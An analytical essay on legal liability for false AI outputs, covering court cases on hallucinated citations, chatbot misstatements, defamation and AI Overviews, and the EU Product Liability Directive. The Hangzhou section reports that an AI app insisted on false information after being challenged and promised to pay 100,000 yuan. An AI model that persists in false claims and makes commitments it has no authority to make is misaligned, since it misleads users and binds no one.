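Some of these errors come from the state. On 29 October 2026, the High Court in London decided a challenge to the prosecution of a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed at the age of 11 ([2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin)). A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment, *R v J*, three times in the record of the decision to continue the case. After the boy's lawyers discovered this, she said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The lawyers answered that the legal principles she had relied on were not in that decision either.

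The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the boy's challenge. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) explains that they asked only whether the principles in the record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. A false citation doesn't make a sound principle wrong, so the boy got no remedy. The judges did not indicate that they would take any action against the prosecutor.

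The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the Guardian understood the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from online legal research. It pointed to its AI policy, which requires human checks for accuracy, and said it had carried out an internal review.

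Earlier in the year, the CPS had admitted citing two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS included them in its first written response and a junior barrister repeated them in a second document. Nobody noticed them when a judge decided whether the appeal could go ahead. The barristers left them out of their final written argument but did not tell the court that the earlier papers contained false citations. The CPS attributed the error to human failure to verify the cases.

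In all these cases, the courts looked at the conduct of the professional and not at the company behind the model.

### A refund in Australia

Clients can also hold professionals to account without going to court. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000 in total.

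The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. As with the prosecutor's record, the conclusions could stand without the false references. A court deciding a legal challenge asks whether the error affected the outcome, but a client who paid for careful work can object to careless work even if its conclusions are right. No court examined the dispute, so it sets no legal precedent.

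### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly told him that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page explaining that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

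In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable to a customer, Moffatt, for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A screenshot of the reply from the airline's chatbot proved what Moffatt had read.

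Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also cited the link to the correct policy in its defence. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

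The chatbot may not have been a generative model. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a wrong answer that an employee had written in advance.

### The medical practice in Hamm

German judges reached a similar result by different reasoning in a case about Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. It is run by two doctors known from social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the AI chatbot answering visitors' questions on the company's website falsely presented the doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In Germany, "specialist" is a protected title that doctors earn through years of further training, so the claim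 could mislead patients about the doctors' training.

A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia sued a company under the law against unfair competition over false claims made by the company's chatbot. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the claims (case 4 UKl 3/25). It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the company responsible whatever data had gone into the chatbot. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The company had therefore broken the law itself, and the association did not have to show that anyone there had approved the answers.

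The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because the question was new. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The Canadian and German decisions agree that a business can't defend itself by treating its chatbot as a separate party. California has excluded a similar defence by statute for AI systems that "autonomously" cause harm. DLA Piper thinks the two decisions may be signs of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their chatbots tell website visitors. That goes too far for the Canadian case, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that tested its chatbot thoroughly might still have a defence.

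### Walters v. OpenAI

The first major ruling on a provider's liability for defamation came from a trial court in Georgia. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights organisation and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which the organisation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl doubted the summary, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

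Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on several independent grounds.

The judge held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT interface included warnings about errors, Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't read the document, and he did not believe the disputed output.

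Walters had also failed to show negligence. OpenAI presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, while Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done differently. He argued in essence that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could make mistakes. Cason replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable however much care it took.

Because Walters was a public figure, American constitutional law also required him to meet the stricter test of "actual malice", by proving that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes invents things did not amount to knowing that this statement was false. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

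Because the court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, it is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced the decision. OpenAI would have won even if ChatGPT had displayed no warnings, since Walters couldn't prove fault or loss. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. The decision is therefore weak support for the view that a general warning protects a provider against defamation claims.

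### A university campus in Hangzhou

In June 2025, a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked an AI app about a university and received false information about its campus. When Liang objected, the app's replies still presented the information as correct. A later reply included a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong and a suggestion that Liang could sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the app's provider.

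The Hangzhou court dismissed the claim because an AI model is not a legal person and so can't make a binding promise, and the provider had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Air Canada had lost partly because its chatbot was not a separate entity, the same principle that worked against the user in Hangzhou. The two results are compatible because Moffatt had asked the airline about its own fares and had good reason to believe the answer, while hardly anyone would expect a company to pay 100,000 yuan because its chatbot had promised the money during an argument.

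Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault. The judges held that a text-generating app is a service, not a product, and that ordinary inaccurate answers usually pose no great danger. They also thought a provider has only limited control over individual outputs. They therefore applied fault-based liability and examined what the provider had done.

Under this approach, providers have a strict duty to keep out illegal content, but no duty to guarantee that everything else is accurate. They must warn users clearly about the technology's limits and take the usual technical measures to make answers more reliable. This provider had placed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the answers, and its system retrieved documents before answering. The court found no fault, and no evidence that the false information had caused Liang any loss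 or influenced any decision. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A Munich publishing company and its subsidiary sell books and magazines through an online shop. In January 2026, when people typed the shop's name into Google, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, they read in an AI Overview that the business was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. The overview also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

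The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich I Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that gives quick protection without a full trial. The injunction prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs.

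Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and so had to act only after somebody alerted it to an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted this argument for ordinary search results in 2018, because search engines can't verify the pages they list and people could hardly use the internet without them.

The Munich judges held that an AI overview is Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in new words and its own order, ended with advice on what to do and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible for the result because only Google can influence the algorithms that produced it. They reasoned that Google could also have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors. They also found that holding Google liable for overviews does not threaten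 search engines as such, because people can search the internet well without overviews.

The judges also reasoned that the publishers had no case against the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for an invented claim that takes some effort to disprove.

German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless. They also did not have to prove every claim false, because whoever makes a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation must prove it true. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews do not prove their allegations.

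The court gave Google's right to free expression little weight against the publishers' interests, because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google also argued that the dispute was over because the text no longer appeared. But Google couldn't rule out that its system would generate the same claims again, so the danger of repetition remained.

The court refused, however, to prohibit the statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also rejected their complaint about a statement that appeared in neither overview but that readers might have inferred from them.

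The judges left open whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. The judgment is also not final. Google announced an appeal, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in June, and no decision on the appeal appears to have been published.

### When warnings protect a company

Comparing the cases requires looking at what each claimant had to prove.

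| Case | Who sued | Was proof of fault required? | Did the claimant show a loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The user | Yes | Yes, C$650.88 | Damages |
| Hamm | A consumer association | No | Not required | Injunction, appeal allowed |
| OpenAI | The person described | Yes | No | Claim dismissed |
| Hangzhou | The user | Yes | No | Claim dismissed |
| Google | The companies described | No | Not required | Injunction, appeal announced |

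Warnings helped the company in two of these cases, for different reasons. In Hangzhou, the law required the provider to take care, and warning users was part of that. In Georgia, the warnings mattered because defamation depends on what readers take a statement to mean. A warning to the reader can therefore defeat a claim by the person the statement is about, even if that person never saw the warning.

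Google similarly argued in Munich that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person who makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if others could disprove it through further research. German courts had already ruled this way on newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The judges also found Google's position hard to reconcile with the purpose of overviews, which would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links anyway.

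The Georgia and Munich courts reached different results partly because the facts differed. ChatGPT had told Riehl, in the same conversation, that it couldn't open the document. Google labelled its text as an AI overview, but the Munich court found no hint in it that the content might be unreliable, and further explanations appeared only if a reader clicked on a three-dot symbol. A prominent warning inside the overview would have weakened this part of the court's reasoning, but it might not have changed the result, because the court also relied on the principle that readers' ability to check a false statement does not excuse it.

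### Users and third parties

A user who sees a warning can decide to check the answer, but the publishers in Munich and Walters in Georgia could not, because other people had asked the questions. A warning helps someone in their position only if it makes those people doubt the answer. Riehl doubted the false accusation against Walters, so it spread no further. The Munich overviews could reach anyone who searched for the shop, including customers deciding whether to buy.

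Warnings protect businesses that deploy a chatbot less than they protect general providers, because customers reasonably expect a company to know its own prices and qualifications. Air Canada's link to the right page was more specific than a general warning about AI, but it didn't protect the airline from liability. The airline could have corrected the answer far more easily than a general provider can prevent every false statement about people and universities.

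### Harm, and the remedy the claimant wants

The Hangzhou court required fault and the Munich court didn't, but much of this difference comes from what the claimants wanted. Liang asked for money, while the publishers wanted Google to stop. German law also normally requires intent or negligence for damages for a violation of this kind. If the publishers had sued for lost sales, they would have had to prove that Google was at fault and that the overviews had caused the loss. The Munich judgment therefore doesn't establish that providers must compensate everyone about whom their models invent something.

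An injunction is valuable to people whose losses are hard to prove. A business, for example, rarely learns which customers read a false claim and went elsewhere. An injunction lets it act before the losses become visible, although it doesn't make up for past losses.

This remedy was available in Munich because of German law. American courts rarely prohibit speech in advance, and the actual-malice rule makes it especially hard for public figures to win damages. In Germany, Walters would not have needed to prove that OpenAI was careless, so he would have had a better chance of an injunction, though not of compensation. The classification of AI also depends on the jurisdiction. An AI app was classified as a service under Chinese law, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

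But the facts would have weakened a claim for damages by Walters or Liang in most legal systems. The only known reader of the accusation against Walters did not believe it, and Liang had not acted on the false information. Moffatt, by contrast, had bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer and could prove what they cost.

### The American cases that could test this

A pending American case has facts closer to those of the Munich case. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company that they had cancelled their contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

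Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who believed the claim and to contracts it lost. If the court treats Wolf River as a private party rather than a public figure, the company will have to prove negligence but not actual malice. It would still have to show what a careful provider would have done differently, which Walters failed to do. No ruling on Google's liability appears to have been published yet.

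The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August, so no court decided whether it was liable. In October 2025 he sued Google over false accusations in its models' output, and Google asked the court to dismiss the case.

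## How can an injured person prove that a closed model was defective?

People who sue over a defective product normally have to prove the defect, their damage and a causal link between the two. A screenshot proves what a chatbot wrote, but not that the model behind it was less safe than it should have been. The provider of a closed model holds most of the evidence about the defect, such as test results, complaints and records of changes.

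The EU has rewritten its product liability law partly because such defects are hard to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps strict liability for defective products, but adds a duty to disclose evidence and lets courts presume some of what a claimant can't prove. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, unless the provider later changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

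### Products and losses under the directive

Article 4 adds software to the list of products. In recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Parliament and Council specify that software includes AI systems, even those customers can only use over the internet, and that an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer.

A company that sells somebody else's model under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses that sell AI agents. A clinic that puts its brand on a chatbot can therefore be liable without fault, although it may know no more about the model's weights than its patients do. This fits badly with the principle that liability should follow control over the risk, which *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) identifies as the basis of the directive. But the patient can also sue the company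 that built the model and, if that company is outside the EU, its importer or representative in the EU.

The directive doesn't cover services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes separating them from products by asking who mainly uses the software. The answer depends on who chose it, who decides when to run it, who enters the input and who checks the output. People who type questions into a chatbot do all of this themselves, so for them the chatbot is a product. A patient whose hospital uses AI to examine a tissue sample does none of it, so the hospital is providing a service, but the maker of the AI system can still be liable for it as a product. The institute calls its test tentative because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

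Article 6 limits compensation to individuals and to three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Compensation covers the cost of recovering someone's family photos if a chatbot suggests a command that erases them, but it doesn't cover the extra tax someone owes because of a chatbot's wrong advice.

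### A patient who follows false advice

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take for his back. The chatbot's answer is twice the safe dose. He takes that amount for several days, which damages his liver and costs him €40,000 in lost wages and medical bills.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The European Law Institute points out that applying this standard does not require examining the code or comparing it with a correct version. A court can judge software by what it does, so in principle the patient can prove a defect without seeing the weights.

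One dangerous answer doesn't prove a defect, however, because people are entitled to expect reasonable safety, not perfection. The existence of a better model doesn't prove one either. The patient will probably have to show how often the chatbot overstates doses, which is hard for one user to do from outside, even if the error harms many people. If the chatbot overstates doses in 2% of conversations and he repeats his question in 20 new ones, he has only a 33% chance of seeing the error again. He would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

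The provider will point to its warnings, but these carry little weight because, under Recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Terms of use that prohibit seeking medical advice from the model don't settle the matter either, because the court has to consider every reasonably foreseeable use, and any provider can foresee questions about painkillers.

### Getting the evidence

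Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The patient's screenshot and medical records might well be enough. He could then request the log of his conversation, the model version, the hidden instructions the model received, its test results on medical questions, and earlier complaints about doses. The provider may have to compile new documents from its records, such as a table of error rates for questions about doses, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Article 9 doesn't clearly oblige the provider to run new tests.

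The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. The patient would rarely need the model's weights, since test results show how often it errs and are easier for a judge to follow.

These rights apply only once a lawsuit has begun. According to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, Germany's draft law creates no general disclosure before trial, so claimants must risk legal costs before they know what the provider's records contain. In an opinion for the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Wagner (2026) adds that the draft gives no right to evidence from third parties. A patient who sues only the clinic may therefore never see the records of the company that built the model.

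### What a court may presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lets facts that are easier to prove stand in for harder ones.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The provider withholds its medical test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Defect | A medical system lacks the logs that the law requires |
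| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | A dose calculator multiplies every dose by ten |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A user of a chatbot that overstates doses suffers an overdose |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The cause lies in the workings of a neural network |

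The last row matters most for closed models. Many national courts demand a high degree of probability, but under this presumption the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof difficult. The patient therefore doesn't have to explain why the model gave this answer, which even the provider may be unable to do. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

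The causal link has two parts. The first runs from the defect to the false answer, and chance complicates it, because even an acceptably safe model would sometimes overstate a dose. If r is the model's actual error rate and s is the rate that the public has to accept, the share of errors due to the defect is

(r − s)/r

Suppose r is the rate of dangerous answers from the defective model and s is the rate from the same model without the defect. If r is 2% and s is 0.1%, the defect accounts for 95% of the dangerous answers, so it very probably accounts for the one the patient received. If s is 1.5%, the defect accounts for only 25%. A court may never do this calculation, but in the second case a provider could use it to argue that the patient would probably have received the same answer from a model without the defect.

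The second part is the link between the answer and the injury, which here includes the patient's decision to take the pills. The European Law Institute notes that the directive doesn't settle how to treat harm that comes about through a person's own choice, and that national laws differ. Under Article 13, a court may also reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault. If the court decided that the patient should have read the leaflet in the box and reduced his compensation by a quarter, he would receive €30,000.

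### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 gives the provider a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the provider knew.

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a provider cannot rely on it just because nobody fully understands why models invent things. If a model answers 2% of questions about doses incorrectly, a test with 1,000 such questions would reveal about 20 errors, even if the testers had no idea what caused them. The defence is more plausible for a failure that occurs once in many millions of conversations.

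Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has succeeded with this defence in 40 years of German practice. Member states may exclude it in some circumstances. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### Is a false answer information or a defect?

The patient could still lose at the outset, because recital 13 also contains the sentence "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The recital gives the content of e-books and media files as examples.

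The sentence reflects a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice. The Austrian newspaper Krone had printed a home remedy that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not liable under the 1985 directive.

Wagner argues that if a chatbot gives the same grossly wrong medical advice, there is no product liability even if someone's health suffers. His main reason is that the concept of a defect leaves no room to weigh freedom of information against other rights, as courts must do when they judge speech. He concedes that another argument for excluding information has weakened, because the Krone judgment relied heavily on the line between products and services, and the new directive covers some services.

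The European Law Institute uses the same remedy as an example but distinguishes the cases differently. In its view, a social media platform that shows a user somebody's post with the mistaken time is only displaying information, like a newspaper. If the platform's AI system composes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the system's functioning has caused the injury, and the platform is liable as its manufacturer. The institute would also hold the platform liable if the system had wrongly learned to pick the recipe with the longest time from many correct ones.

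For bodily injury, the institute has the better argument. Free speech conflicts most often with reputation, which Article 6 already does not cover. A broad exclusion for information would also protect an app that wrongly tells a user that a cancerous mole is harmless, since its output is information too. This is hard to reconcile with the decision to list AI systems as products. Wagner's position does avoid an odd result of the institute's view, which makes a provider liable for a sentence that a publisher could print in a book without product liability.

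The institute's distinction also creates a problem of proof. The claimant may need the provider's log of the documents the system retrieved to show that the chatbot composed the false sentence rather than copying it.

MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will rely on the Krone judgment, but suggests that a model might count as a "related service", a digital component that a product needs in order to function. The directive's example of such a service is live traffic data in a navigation system. In a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, the American judge Anne Conway made a distinction similar to the institute's. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas expressed in it, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI product liability*.

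### Losing money or a reputation

The bank customer who lost money because a chatbot got the charge for early repayment wrong cannot claim under the directive, even with clear proof of a defect. The teacher cannot claim for the invented criminal record either, even if it cost her the job. This is because recital 24 confirms that purely financial loss and violations of privacy don't trigger liability, and Article 6 does not list damage to reputation. If the teacher develops a medically recognised depression, she could seek compensation for the illness and for income she loses through it, but not for the dismissal itself.

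The customer can still sue the bank under other law, for breach of contract or negligence, and the teacher can sue for defamation. Wagner considers general tort law the right way to protect reputations, because it lets courts balance competing rights. But the directive's disclosure duty and presumptions don't apply to these claims. The customer can manage without them, since the bank's own price list shows that the answer was false. The teacher would have more difficulty if she had to prove that the provider was careless.

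The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. As Wagner describes it, the directive would have left the grounds for liability to national law and added only rules on access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*. It formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, after concluding that Parliament and the member states' governments would not agree (*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)).

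*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that claimants would have gained access to documentation on high-risk systems, which the AI Act opens only to authorities. This right would have helped a rejected job applicant more than the teacher, because an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

Some politicians want to revive the plan. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that its withdrawal left in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in a debate that October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But fining the provider under the Act would not compensate the teacher.

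### Member states that miss the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. In the summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws, and seven, including France, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

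A private person can't normally enforce an EU directive directly against a company, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

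### American law

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and product liability varies from state to state. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts usually ask whether the provider of a service took reasonable care, while product liability is usually strict. For a defective design, however, courts may also consider whether a safer alternative existed. This test is harder for claimants than the EU's, because they may have to propose a change to a model that only its maker can inspect. But American claimants can usually demand internal documents before trial, and these could include the provider's own tests of a safer version.

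Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else. The law doesn't provide claimants with evidence or presume that the system was defective.

Several federal proposals would go further. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. It is less clear whether an invented accusation would count as an action, or whether a user who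 follows bad advice would count as a third party.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes special statutes for AI, arguing that the general law on fraud, contracts and harm already applies to it, and that hasty rules become outdated and favour the large companies that help to write them. Courts have resolved many chatbot disputes with old rules, but those rules developed for cases where claimants could usually find out what had gone wrong. Dickinson's argument is also weaker against general rules on evidence, such as the EU's, which apply to every kind of product.

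### Terms of service, indemnities and insurance

An injured person who wins a case may still bear part of the loss, because providers use their terms of service to leave as much of it as possible with users. The blog essay *Microsoft wrote the perfect confession and you'll pay the bill* gives examples. Google tells users in its terms for Gemini not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice, and Microsoft used the phrase "for entertainment purposes only". Other terms limit compensation to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is €240 for someone with a subscription of €20 a month.

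Article 15 bars contracts from reducing a manufacturer's liability under the directive, so such limits have no effect on the injured patient's claim. The article doesn't help the bank's customer, whose loss falls outside the directive. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. A consumer could challenge such a clause under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, but would have to persuade a court that it was unfair.

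Companies can also agree on how to divide losses among themselves without changing what the patient receives. One way is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs. Suppose the clinic and the provider are both liable for the patient's €40,000. Under Article 12, he can demand the full amount from either. If he chooses the provider, and the clinic has agreed to indemnify it, the clinic ultimately pays. A small software company can also have its customers agree in advance not to claim anything back from it.

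In many American states, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, so the division of blame affects how much the victim collects. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted blame from a generative AI system to its user. If a jury assigns 60% of a $100,000 loss to a user who has no money, the victim collects only $40,000. The paper therefore proposes making negligent users and deployers of generative AI each liable for the whole amount. It found little reason to fear that jurors would then wrongly find an innocent company at fault to make sure the victim was paid.

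A long-standing argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers through the price. Wagner traces this argument to the Californian judge Roger Traynor, who made it in 1944. If a chatbot with 10 million subscribers causes injuries that cost €20 million a year, spreading the cost adds €2 to each annual subscription.

It works only if insurers can estimate the risk and are willing to cover it. Before the directive was adopted, ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* warned that companies might struggle to find full or affordable cover because the uses of software are so hard to predict. Since January 2026, standard clauses from the American company Verisk have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general business policies. A clinic that had such an exclusion and had agreed to indemnify the provider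 would have to pay for the patient's liver damage itself.
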